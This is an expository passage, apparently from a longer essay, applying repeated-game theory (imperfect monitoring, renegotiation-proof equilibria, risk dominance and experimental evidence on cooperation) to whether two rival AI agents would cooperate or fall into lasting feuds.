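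They also prove a partial converse. Suppose the signals are public, each player's action generates its own independent signal, and no signal is extremely rare. If detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, the players can reach almost any payoffs that improve on the equilibria of a single round, but if it is small enough, they can do almost nothing beyond single-round play. Patience therefore helps an agent little if it learns even more slowly than it discounts.

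The requirement is harder to meet in groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *Repeated games with many players*, found that cooperation is impossible when the information the signals can carry, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than the discount rate. The conditions for cooperation are far stricter if the group relies on rewarding and punishing everyone together.

### Why faster rounds may not help

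With perfect monitoring, splitting a month into hourly rounds raises δ and makes cooperation easier when the agents are dividing a flow of computing power. Shorter rounds may not help when the log is unreliable. Pearce and colleagues separate three changes that have the same effect under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, shorter periods during which actions stay fixed, and shorter delays before information arrives. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps, but the other two changes make cooperation harder when interest rates are already low.

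An hour of observation contains less information than a month. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that, for signals that build up steadily over time, detectability per round shrinks in proportion to the length of the round. But 1 − δ shrinks in the same proportion, so shortening the round leaves their ratio unchanged, and what matters is how much the agents discount real time.

For example, suppose suspicious incidents occur at random, on average once a month if both agents cooperate and three times a month if one cheats. Nobody can tell who caused an incident, so any punishment falls on both. If the agents review the log monthly, they can reserve punishment for months with five or more incidents. That happens in 0.37% of months when both cooperate and in 18.5% when one cheats, a likelihood ratio of about 50, so their average payoff can reach 2.96. If rounds last a minute and the agents react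 to each round separately, two incidents almost never fall in the same round. The agents then have to react to single incidents, which are only three times as likely under cheating, and the highest average payoff drops to about 3 − 2/(3 − 1) = 2.

The problem is worse when the signals are good news, such as completed tasks. Suppose the agents complete an average of three joint tasks a month if both cooperate, and one if either cheats. With monthly reviews, they can punish a month without a completed task, which happens 5% of the time under cooperation and 37% under cheating. The ceiling on their payoff is then about 2.69. With daily reviews, they would have to punish a day without a completed task, but 90% of days are like that even when both cooperate. The likelihood ratio is only 1.07, and the formula gives a ceiling of −26. This is far below the payoff from mutual defection, so no plan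 that treats the agents alike can sustain cooperation.

Agents can use this result in reverse by agreeing to check the log less often. If they see the earlier log, which shows a false defection in about 2% of rounds, only every second round and punish only when both rounds look bad, the threat deters cheating in both rounds, but a false alarm requires errors in both. The ceiling rises from 2.96 to 2.98. Because punishment is rarer, it has to be much larger, which requires a δ of about 0.98. With reviews every third round, the required δ rises to more than 0.999. The agents must also not see the log between reviews, because an agent that knew the first round had looked clean could defect in the second without risking punishment.

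This works against the natural wish to react to a rival at machine speed. Responding quickly cuts short the gain from cheating, but agents that act on every new log entry also start more conflicts when no one has cheated.

### When each agent has its own log

Under private monitoring, the agents may also disagree about whether a punishment has begun. Suppose both intend to play grim trigger, and after the first round one agent's log records a defection. If the agent believes that its rival is following the plan, it must conclude that its own log is wrong. If the two logs err independently, the rival's log has probably recorded cooperation, so the agent would do better to keep cooperating than to punish a rival that isn't expecting it. But if both agents reason this way, neither ever punishes, and both can cheat.

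One solution is to make an agent indifferent between its actions, so that it doesn't matter what it believes about the other's log. Michele Piccione, and Jeffrey Ely with Juuso Välimäki, published equilibria of this kind in 2002. In the running example with δ = 0.9, agent A can start by cooperating and then choose its next move as follows:

| A's last move | What A saw B do | Probability that A cooperates next |
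|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.44 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.72 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.44 |

With accurate logs, any sequence of cooperation and defection that B chooses earns it a discounted total of 30, or an average of 3. If B defects against a cooperator, for instance, it gains 2 at once and loses 2 in expected later payoffs. Every plan is therefore a best reply, including the one in the table, so both agents can follow that plan regardless of what either believes. With private errors of 1%, slightly adjusted probabilities still give each agent an average of 2.98.

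In 2006 Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski proved a full folk theorem for games with almost perfect private monitoring. It covers all games with finitely many players and actions that meet the usual condition that players' payoffs can vary independently, and it needs neither communication nor a shared random signal. If errors are rare enough and the players patient enough, they can approximate any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minmax payoff. The proof divides the game into long blocks and makes each player indifferent between a generous and a harsh way of playing each block, so the player is willing to use either one to reward or punish another player.

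Cavounidis, Hörner and colleagues (2025) later showed that such cooperation can be fragile. A Blackwell equilibrium must remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ, a requirement that rules out little when monitoring is perfect. They found that when players receive private signals that err independently, it rules out everything except permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

An agent that punishes because it is indifferent stops punishing when the numbers are slightly off. The probabilities in the table above make B exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting at δ = 0.9. If δ is really 0.95, B expects to lose about 2.15 by defecting against a cooperator, more than the 2 it gains, so it prefers always to cooperate. B then won't punish A, and A can defect freely. At δ = 0.85, B prefers always to defect.

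These two results are consistent because Hörner and Olszewski let the strategies depend on the exact δ. Which one describes real agents better depends on how precisely they optimise. At δ = 0.95, an agent that carried out a punishment it should have skipped would lose less than 0.2 in total, and one that tolerates such losses could keep cooperating. Assuming that errors are independent is also a strong assumption. If a power failure shows up in both logs as sabotage, an agent that sees an attack has reason to think its rival sees one too, and ordinary punishments become believable again. Agents could also exchange logs, although each would need a reason to report honestly.

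### Deviations without a culprit

With only two agents and an accurate log, each knows that any defection it didn't commit was the other's. They can't infer this if both act through many intermediaries, or if a third party could have defected. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies several language models that each advise a large population of clients. The clients play many games at once, following their model's instructions. The models see how the clients acted but not which model advised which client.

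In one example, a planner, a burglar and a driver are questioned after a heist, and each blames one of the others. If each is blamed once, all go free with a payoff of 0. If two of them blame the third, that one gets −2.1 and the other two get 1 each. Three models advise the suspects. Each model advises 80% of the suspects in one role and 10% in each of the other two. The models could agree on a cycle in which planners blame burglars, burglars blame drivers and drivers blame planners, so that everyone goes free.

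Suppose 1% too many burglars blame the planner. Some model has deviated, but all three advise some burglars, so the figures alone do not show which one. If the other two models knew which one it was, they could easily punish it by having their clients blame the role it mostly advises, which would hold its payoff to at most about −0.59.

Shaki and colleagues solve the problem with random tests. The models take turns under review. The one under review usually follows the agreement, but at secret, randomly chosen times it gives all its clients in a role the same instruction, which visibly shifts the totals. If another model is cheating often enough to profit, one of its deviations will eventually coincide with a test, and the combined shift will be larger than the reviewed model could have caused alone. The others then clear the reviewed model and move on to the next. If they see too many shifts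 small enough for the reviewed model to have caused alone, they punish it for a fixed time.

If the models are patient enough, they can get as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than their minmax payoff. They do so in an approximate equilibrium, where no model can gain more than a small chosen amount by deviating. This result also requires the models to know what share of the clients each of them advises, and the clients to follow their advice. Two rival AI agents may not know how many copies the other runs or how many other agents are active, in which case they could not calculate how large a shift either could have caused.

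### Conflicts that outlast the evidence

In the examples so far, the agents know each other's goals and are uncertain only about each other's actions. *Cycles of Conflict* (Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, 2014) adds uncertainty about goals, because each of two groups suspects that the other may consist of extremists who never act in good faith. The groups play a series of coordination games in which each side benefits from trusting if the other side trusts too. Each generation sees only a recent record of the other side's actions, in which a friendly act sometimes looks hostile.

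A single misperception can start a conflict between two groups that both prefer peace. The group that thinks it saw a hostile act responds with hostility, the other group takes this as evidence of extremism and responds in kind, and later generations continue the conflict. But the longer the groups have interacted, the more chances there have been for a misunderstanding, so a hostile act gradually becomes weaker evidence of extremism.

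For instance, suppose a group initially believes there is a 5% chance that the other group is extremist, and each friendly act has a 1% chance of looking hostile. If there has been only one chance for an error, a hostile act raises that estimate to 84%. After six chances, the same act raises it to only 47%, and after twenty, to 22%. Eventually a group decides that the fighting probably began by mistake and tries a friendly act. If the other group isn't extremist, peace returns until the next misperception.

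This conflict ends because the two sides can no longer tell how it began. Unlike the feud equilibrium, it ends without any change in what they want or any agreement between them. Agents in the feud equilibrium would gain nothing from recognizing that they cannot tell how their conflict began, since they never doubted each other's motives. Observation errors also do little to end their feud.

### How people cope with errors

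In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, published in 2012, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested whether people adapt their strategies to noise. They had 384 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Participants learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only the other player's actual move, not the intended one.

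Even when both players tried to cooperate, noise produced at least one defection in 23% of rounds, or nearly two rounds in a typical game of eight. Cooperating meant paying a cost to give the other player a benefit 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as large. Participants cooperated 32% of the time at the lowest ratio, where cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 49 to 61% of the time at the higher ratios, where it was.

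At the highest ratio, the experimenters also varied the error rate. Cooperation was no lower with an error rate of 1/16 (82% of rounds) than without errors (78%), but it fell to 59% with a rate of 1/8.

Participants seem to have coped with errors by being slower to punish. In the noisy games where cooperation was an equilibrium, they still cooperated in 63 to 77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42% in similar games without errors. They were also somewhat more likely to return to cooperation after it broke down (18 to 33% of rounds, compared with 6 to 28%). About 65% used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with 28% without errors.

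Few people played tit-for-tat. The most common cooperative strategies punished only after two defections, or were versions of grim trigger that waited for two or three. Few people used win-stay, lose-shift either, which does well in evolutionary models. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and otherwise defects, so a single error leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that people find it strange to cooperate just after both have defected.

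Where cooperation was an equilibrium, lenient strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones. In every treatment, though, a substantial number of participants always defected, which makes sense only if they expected most others to do the same. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists Camerer and colleagues' 2016 replication of the study as successful.

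The participants faced an easier problem than two agents with separate logs would. Both players saw the same moves, and each knew when their own move had gone wrong, so a player who defected by accident could expect retaliation and understand the reason for it.

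## Whether rivals can agree to end a punishment

One objection to the idea that feuds would be permanent is that the agents could talk and agree to stop. Both know that they lose by fighting, and they will be dealing with each other indefinitely.

The same objection threatens cooperation. In the lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Ray (2006) imagines players who agree on a plan and then "turn off all conversation", so that they carry out any punishment that is due. If they can still talk after a defection, they have a shared reason to ignore the defection and resume cooperating. If they expect to do that, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection.

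### Plans that both agents would abandon

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, turned this idea into a test. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it has no point at which both players would be strictly better off jumping to another point in the same equilibrium. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same condition.

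The feud in which the agents alternate between war and truce fails this test. At δ = 0.9, each agent's average payoff is about −1.11 at the start of a war round and −0.89 at the start of a truce. Both would therefore gain by skipping the war round. If they did so every time, they would defect in every round, which is also an equilibrium, and each would get an average payoff of 1.

Grim trigger also fails, because both agents would rather return to the start of the plan than keep defecting. The milder threat of one round of mutual attack fails for the same reason. At δ = 0.9, each agent gets an average payoff of 2.4 if they carry out the attack and 3 if they skip it.

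Farrell and Maskin point out that ignoring past moves because nobody can change them would rule out every threat, and therefore all cooperation. They let past moves determine which of two continuations the players follow, but only if one player prefers the first and the other prefers the second. If both prefer the same continuation, they follow that one whatever happened before.

### A punishment the victim wants to keep

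Cooperation can survive renegotiation if the punishment benefits the victim. Farrell had claimed in early notes that it would not survive in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but van Damme (1989) showed that it can in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*. In his strategy, the offender repents by cooperating for one round while the victim defects, as in contrite tit-for-tat with an accurate log.

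The payoffs in the running example are:

| | Round of the defection | Next round | Round after that | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offender, if it repents at once** | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Offender, if it refuses once** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Victim, if the offender repents at once** | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The offender gains 1 now if it refuses the penance, but it still has to repent in the next round, when it gets 0 instead of 3. It therefore accepts the penance if 3δ is at least 1, which means δ is at least 1/3. The penance reduces a defector's payoff as much as tit-for-tat's retaliation does, so it also deters defection if δ is at least 2/3.

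The offender would like to skip the penance and return to cooperation, where each gets 3 per round, but the victim would refuse because it gets 5 in the penance round. At δ = 0.9, the victim's average payoff from the start of the penance is 3.2 and the offender's is 2.7.

Agents with a δ below 2/3 need a longer penance. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.58. At δ = 1/2, grim trigger's threshold, the agents can toss a shared coin after each round to decide whether the penance ends. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, a reply to van Damme, credit him with the general result that the possibility of renegotiation doesn't raise the patience needed for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

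The result also holds in the running example when attacks are possible. If the offender must cooperate while the victim attacks it, the penance lowers the offender's payoff by 6 and deters defection when δ is at least 1/3, just as a round of mutual attack does. The victim gets 4, so it still prefers the penance to ordinary cooperation. The victim could get 5 by defecting instead of attacking, but the agents can deter that by making the victim do penance in turn.

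### When every punishment hurts both sides

Repentance works in the prisoner's dilemma because the victim can profit from the offender's penance. This is harder to arrange in other games. Farrell and Maskin analyse two firms that compete on price. A firm punishing its rival must charge enough to earn a profit, but the rival can then undercut it slightly and take the market. They find that patient firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least about 32% of it.

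In one of their examples, renegotiation eliminates cooperation. The players play a version of stone-scissors-paper in which a win pays 1 and a loss or tie pays nothing. They could take turns winning, for an average of 1/2 each. But no action can limit one player's payoff while still rewarding the other for punishing, so the only payoffs that pass the weak test are the 1/3 each that they get from choosing at random.

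Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, argued that players would sometimes carry out a punishment that hurts both of them. Suppose two grim-trigger players have fallen into mutual defection, and one proposes to forget it and start grim trigger again. If they have good reason to accept now, they will have the same reason after the next defection, so no credible threat would enforce the new agreement. Under Pearce's definition, players don't switch to an agreement that they would later have the same reason to cancel.

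The players can still switch to a plan based on repentance, which is credible because the victim would refuse to cancel the penance. Pearce's definition therefore rules out feuds, and even grim trigger, in the running example once δ is at least 2/3. The definition matters most where no such plan exists and every punishment hurts all the players. The weak test then rules out all cooperation that depends on a threat, while Pearce's definition allows punishments that no credible agreement could improve on. According to Farrell and Maskin, Pearce showed that the payoff players lose through renegotiation approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

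Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested what people do when any punishment hurts both players. Pairs of participants set prices in two periods. In the first period, each earned 60 if both chose a high price, but a player who undercut the other earned 114. In the second period, each earned 120 if both chose high prices, 90 if both chose medium prices and 30 if both chose low prices.

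A player who cheats in the first period gains 54. The threat of low prices in the second period is enough to deter this, because the cheat would then lose 90, but the threat of medium prices is too weak, because the cheat would lose only 30. If the players can talk between the periods, however, they should agree on high prices for the second, whatever happened in the first. The theory therefore predicts that letting them talk at that point will destroy collusion.

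In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, participants colluded more when they could chat between periods as well as before the game, although theory predicted that renegotiation would undermine collusion by weakening punishments. Collusion also never declined in this treatment, whereas with chat only before the game it rose, declined and then recovered. The theory was partly right about the mechanism, because participants did try to talk their way out of punishments, and the average financial punishment for cheating was the lowest of all the treatments with communication. But victims also used the chat to reproach cheats, often and enthusiastically, and Cooper and Kühn think these reproaches replaced the financial punishment.

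The result is evidence against the prediction that forgiveness always invites cheating, at least among people who dislike being told off. It is weaker evidence about ending a feud, because each game lasted only two periods and participants then changed partners.

### Feuds that pass the weak test

The weak test rules out the feud with wars and truces, but it allows some plans that are just as bad. Permanent mutual defection passes because it has only one continuation, so the agents have nothing else in the plan to switch to. Ray treats this as a conceptual problem with the definition.

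Feuds can also pass the test. Suppose the agents take turns attacking, and the one under attack defects. Each gets 0 when it attacks and −2 when it is attacked, for an average of about −1. An agent that skips its turn gains 1 at once, but under the optimal penal code described earlier, the other agent then attacks it in every later round. At any δ above about 0.58, the agent that skipped loses more from these attacks than it gained.

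The two agents' payoffs add up to −2 in every round of this plan, including its punishments. Jumping to a different point in the plan can therefore help one agent only by hurting the other, so they would never both want to do it. The plan is about as bad for them as the original feud, but it passes the weak test because they suffer at different times.

Farrell and Maskin prove a general version of this for patient players. A pair of average payoffs can pass the weak test if, for each player, there is some pair of actions that gives that player less than its average, even if it responds as well as it can, and gives the other at least its own average. In the running example, having the offender cooperate while the other agent attacks meets this condition for any averages above −2 and up to 4. That range covers nearly every feud the agents could sustain without the test.

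Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The payoffs above are enough to check the feud with alternating attacks without the theorem.

### Comparing a plan with other plans

Farrell and Maskin's *strong* test also lets the players consider other plans. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and never leaves both players worse off than some other equilibrium that passes the weak test. When δ is at least 2/3, cooperation supported by repentance passes the weak test and gives each agent 3. The strong test therefore rules out permanent mutual defection and every feud. The repentance plan passes because no feasible outcome is better for both agents than cooperation or the penance.

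The strong test has two weaknesses. In some games no plan passes it, as Farrell and Maskin show for patient firms competing on price. They also suspect the test is too strict, since it lets players reject a plan in favour of an alternative that may itself fail the test.

As Farrell and Maskin describe it, Bernheim and Ray's solution lets a group of equilibria survive a challenge if it can challenge the challenger in return, directly or through a chain of other groups. Players might resist switching to a better plan if they expect to return to their current one later. Some group always survives, but the results can be odd. In the prisoner's dilemma, only plans that run in cycles survive at some intermediate values of δ.

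*Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1989) considers games whose players are in identical positions and so presumably have equal bargaining power. Under its definition, a single player can object to a continuation if another self-enforcing agreement would never leave any player that badly off, whatever happened. At δ = 0.9, the repentance plan never leaves either agent with an average below 2.7, so an agent getting −1 in a feud has a credible objection.

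This definition also rules out some lopsided outcomes that the strong test allows. Suppose one agent averages 4.2 and the other 1.2. Patient agents can sustain this arrangement under the strong test, because no change would help both. With equal bargaining power, the exploited agent can object on its own, since it could never do as badly under the repentance plan. This argument depends on the two agents being in the same position, so it is harder to apply to AI systems with very different resources.

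### Offers that backfire

All of these tests check whether the agents would prefer another plan, but none specifies how one agent proposes it or what happens if the other refuses. Safronov and Strulovici (2017), in *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms*, add explicit offers to the repeated game. After a round, one player may get the chance to propose a new plan, which the other accepts or rejects. Safronov and Strulovici assume that the players carry out any plan they agree on.

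Even so, two players can remain stuck in a situation that both dislike. Suppose the agents in the running example defect in every round and get 1 each, and one of them considers proposing that they cooperate and get 3 each. Both expect that if the other agent rejects the proposal, the proposer will have to cooperate in most rounds while the other agent defects, so the proposer will average 0.5 and the other agent about 4.7. The other agent would therefore reject the offer, so neither makes one. Proposing to abolish the rule that penalizes a rejected proposer doesn't help, because the other agent would gain by rejecting that offer too.

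Safronov and Strulovici compare this to a dictatorship in which citizens are rewarded for rejecting and punishing anyone who proposes a rebellion. Slantchev describes a similar belief in the Vietnam War, that the side that first tried to stop fighting would get worse terms.

An agent can limit how bad things get by making an offer too good to refuse. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2014), an earlier version of the work, calculates this limit for patient players who can make frequent offers. In the running example, an agent can average at most 5, by always defecting while the other always cooperates. If one agent offers the other nearly that much, the other cannot expect a better reward for refusing. The agent that makes the offer gets about 0.

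Either agent can therefore surrender, which is better than a feud at −1 but worse than mutual defection at 1. A feud cannot last if it leaves either agent with less than 0 per round. Mutual defection can last, and so can an average of 0.2 each, which very patient agents would get by fighting in one round out of five and keeping a truce in the rest.

The three approaches give the following verdicts on very patient agents:

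| Plan | Average payoff | Weak test | Strong test | Frequent explicit offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **War and truce in alternation** | −1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| **Taking turns to attack** | −1 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| **Permanent mutual defection** | 1 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| **Cooperation with grim trigger** | 3 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| **Cooperation with repentance** | 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

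The limit of 0 depends on frequent opportunities to make offers. If the chance that either agent can make an offer in a given round is 1 − δ (1% at δ = 0.99), Safronov and Strulovici's result rules out only averages below about −1.33, so a feud averaging −1 could survive.

### Whether to believe an offer

The agents must also believe that an accepted offer will be carried out. If both treat every message as meaningless, they can remain in any equilibrium of the original game, including the worst feuds.

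An offer to end a punishment is not evidence that the sender intends to cooperate. Cooper and Kühn discuss two conditions for believing a message. The sender must want to do what it says if it is believed, and, more controversially, it must want to be believed only if it is telling the truth. An offer to cooperate, backed by repentance, meets the first condition when δ is at least 2/3. It fails the second because an agent that plans to defect also wants its rival to cooperate, since it would then get 5 instead of 1.

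Patient agents may not need much trust, however. Suppose an agent in the original feud, with a δ of 0.9, receives an offer to stop attacking permanently. If the offer is sincere, accepting is worth about 20 in discounted payoffs. If the rival attacks anyway, the agent loses only about 0.9 overall by holding back. Accepting is therefore worthwhile if the offer has at least a 4% chance of being sincere.

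The agent needs much more trust in the offer if a trick could do lasting damage. If the rival could use the truce to steal research worth 200, the agent would have to be about 91% sure that the offer was sincere. It might insist on keeping its defences in place during the truce, or on ending the feud in stages so that neither side ever has that much at risk.

Tricking a rival into a new agreement is especially attractive if the agent that breaks it can return to the original plan. Farrell and Maskin describe a theory by the economist Geir Asheim in which either player can insist on this at any time. One agent could pretend to accept a ceasefire, exploit the other's restraint, and then invoke the original plan. Both agents broke that plan when they stopped punishing, so under its rules neither is punished for what it did during the ceasefire. An agent that foresees this will reject the ceasefire,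 even though both would gain if they kept to it.

If two patient agents can make frequent offers and carry out the ones they accept, negotiation is a good reason to doubt that they would fight forever. It is a weaker reason to expect them to cooperate, because they could stop attacking each other and still defect in every round.

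## Which equilibrium gets played

At δ = 0.9, the two agents in the running example can cooperate for 3 each, defect for 1 each, or feud for about −1.1 each. All three are equilibria, but that doesn't explain how the agents came to expect one rather than another. On the third view described at the start, predicting cooperation is as premature as predicting endless punishment, because either prediction needs a theory of *equilibrium selection*, an account of which equilibrium players end up in and why.

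Economists have often skipped this step by assuming that players reach an equilibrium where no other outcome would be better for everyone. In the running example, that assumption predicts cooperation only because it rules out the alternatives from the start.

### The risk of cooperating alone

Grim trigger is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2, but we calculate that threshold by assuming that the other agent also plays grim trigger. The payoff from cooperating while the other agent defects therefore doesn't affect the threshold. If that payoff were −100 instead of 0, the threshold would still be 1/2, but cooperating would be far riskier for an agent unsure of what its rival would do.

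John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's concept of *risk dominance* takes this danger into account. When players choose between two strategies, one is risk dominant if it is the best reply to an opponent that is equally likely to choose either. A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, so economists usually compare only grim trigger and permanent defection. In the running example without attacks, the discounted totals at δ = 0.9 are:

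| | Rival plays grim trigger | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Play grim trigger** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

Starting with cooperation gains 16 if the rival also plays grim trigger and loses 1 if it always defects, so it is worthwhile if the chance of grim trigger is above 1/17, or about 6%. At δ = 0.6, the possible gain and loss are both 1, so the chance has to be above 1/2. Cooperation is risk dominant at any δ above 0.6.

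In general, the chance must exceed (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). This threshold is the size of the *basin of attraction* of permanent defection, the range of beliefs about the rival that make defecting the better choice.

| δ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of grim trigger that makes cooperating worthwhile** | 100% | 50% | 20% | 6% | 1% |

Patience makes cooperation worth trying even for an agent that is almost certain its rival will defect. This is a better argument for cooperation between patient agents than the folk theorem provides, although permanent defection is still an equilibrium.

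*Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives a critical discount factor from axioms about how players should choose between equilibria. This threshold is always higher than the standard one, and in the running example it is 0.6 instead of 0.5. In the paper's experiment, when only one of the two thresholds predicted that a change in the game would affect cooperation, participants behaved as the new threshold predicted. An earlier working paper, *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* (Spagnolo and Blonski), concluded that cooperation is often an implausible equilibrium.

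Risk dominance depends heavily on the payoff of a lone cooperator. If that payoff were −7 instead of 0, cooperation would be risk dominant only when δ is above about 0.83. Two agents that would each lose a lot by cooperating alone therefore need much more patience, or much more confidence in each other, than the standard threshold implies.

### When the rival may want a feud

When agents can attack, a rival may be worse than a permanent defector. Suppose an agent at δ = 0.9 believes that its rival will either play grim trigger or follow the rules of the alternating feud. If the agent plays grim trigger and meets a feuding rival, it suffers an attack in the first round and then defects forever. The rival never grants a truce because the agent never joins in the war rounds, so the agent's discounted total is −21, compared with about −11 if it had feuded from the start. Playing grim trigger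 is now worthwhile only if the chance that the rival also plays it is above 28%. Greater patience lowers this threshold only slightly, and never below 25%.

The result changes if the agents respond to an attack more flexibly. Suppose each agent either starts the feud at once or cooperates until someone attacks and then joins the feud. An agent that cooperates first now loses only about 1.9, compared with feuding from the start, if its rival feuds at once. It gains about 36 if its rival also cooperates first. A 5% chance of a cooperative rival is enough to make cooperating first worthwhile, and the required chance falls towards zero as the agents become more patient.

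Patience therefore makes cooperation a safe choice only if an agent can test its rival's intentions without risking much. In that case, it should nearly always try cooperation first. It has less reason to do so if a rival could steal its research in one unguarded round, or if its own response to a rival's failure to cooperate would leave it under attack forever.

### How people choose

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) introduced the basin measure to explain how human players behave. Their later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, final version 2018), tested it on much more data, drawn from 15 papers and covering 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. Participants saw each other's moves without errors, and after each round the game continued with a fixed probability, which serves as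 δ. They played several of these games, usually with a new partner each time.

From these data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0, a slightly weaker temptation than in the running example:

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10.5%** | 49% | 30% | 20% |
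| **50%** | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| **89.5%** | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The prospect of future rounds hardly affected beginners, but it strongly affected people who had played many games. This explains why experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, in which participants played only one game under each set of conditions, found weak and inconsistent effects.

It also limits what we can learn from the experiments about two agents that cannot be eliminated. They play a single game that never ends, so they can't learn by starting new games with other partners. Unless they already have relevant experience, the first column may be the best guide to how they begin.

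The survey also compared games according to whether cooperation was an equilibrium and whether it was risk dominant. The share of participants who cooperated in the first round was:

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation is not an equilibrium** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| **Cooperation is an equilibrium** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **Cooperation is not risk dominant** | 36% | 16% | 20% |
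| **Cooperation is risk dominant** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, experienced people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. Risk dominance made cooperation more common but did not guarantee it. Cooperation was risk dominant under three sets of payoffs with δ = 0.875. Under the most favourable set, 86% of participants cooperated at the start of their seventh game, but under the other two only about a third did.

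The basin measure accounts for much of this difference. Cooperating was worthwhile in the first of those games if participants believed there was just a 5% chance that their partner would cooperate, compared with 29% and 35% in the other two. Cooperation was high only when the basin of permanent defection was small. Even then, some people defected, and Dal Bó and Fréchette could not explain why they passed up such a profitable opportunity.

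Participants showed signs of learning what kind of partner to expect. They were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with their next partner if their last one had started by cooperating, and about 6 points more likely if their last game had happened to last 15 rounds instead of 5. Where beliefs start close to the edge of the basin of attraction, a few chance encounters could therefore send two similar groups towards opposite outcomes.

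People also seem to cooperate mostly because it benefits them. How much participants gave away in a separate, one-sided sharing task predicted their cooperation only in games where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between cooperation and risk aversion, gender or patience. However, one study found that groups with high scores on an intelligence test learned to cooperate when δ was high, while groups with low scores did not, though both started out alike.

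This is encouraging for self-interested agents, since they don't need to be kind to behave as these participants did. But the participants could only cooperate or defect, so the experiments provide evidence about the choice between cooperation and mutual defection, but not about how often people fall into feuds.

### The strategies people use

An agent's first move depends on its guess about the rival's whole strategy, so it matters which strategies are common. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, permanent defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most behaviour in 15 of 17 games. Unconditional cooperation was rare in nearly all of them. People therefore support cooperation with threats, but many use tit-for-tat, whose threats a self-interested player would not always want to carry out.

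More patience shifted people towards conditional cooperation, but some still defected. In one experiment, participants chose their strategies directly and faced a stronger temptation to defect than in the running example. About 53% chose permanent defection at δ = 0.5, 47% at 0.75, 14% at 0.9 and 22% at 0.95. At δ = 0.9, 56% chose grim trigger or tit-for-tat, more than twice the 22% chance of meeting a conditional cooperator that would justify cooperating.

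Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, proposed that people instead play a "Semi-Grim" strategy, in which they cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and randomise when only one player defected. He showed that Blonski and colleagues' threshold is also the point at which an equilibrium of this type can survive imperfect monitoring. When he later argued that most experienced participants randomise, Dal Bó and Fréchette replied that five simple strategies without randomisation matched every choice in 84% of the later games that lasted more than one round.

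The strategies people use also matter for ending conflicts. An agent that wants to restore cooperation would need to know whether its rival plays tit-for-tat or the unforgiving grim trigger, but the two behave identically until someone defects.

### Populations that never settle

Evolutionary models replace reasoning about the rival with trial and error. A population of players uses various strategies, successful strategies spread, and new ones occasionally appear by mutation. This process might eventually settle on a single equilibrium, and theorists have shown that only cooperative strategies can be evolutionarily stable under certain conditions.

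Without such conditions, no equilibrium lasts. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, start from the fact that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable. Many are *neutrally stable*, meaning no single mutant does better than the resident strategy, though some do equally well. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2018 follow-up, every Nash equilibrium can be undermined by some sequence of mutants, and simulated populations move between equilibria with very different levels of cooperation.

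Three strategies are enough to see how cooperation collapses: tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and permanent defection. Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak studied evolution among these three in 2005, as *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* recounts. In the running example at δ = 0.9, suppose everyone starts with tit-for-tat:

1. Unconditional cooperators appear. They earn the same 30 as everyone else, so their share drifts up and down by chance.
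2. If their share passes about 44%, a permanent defector earns more than 30 on average, because it gets 50 from each unconditional cooperator and 14 from each tit-for-tat player.
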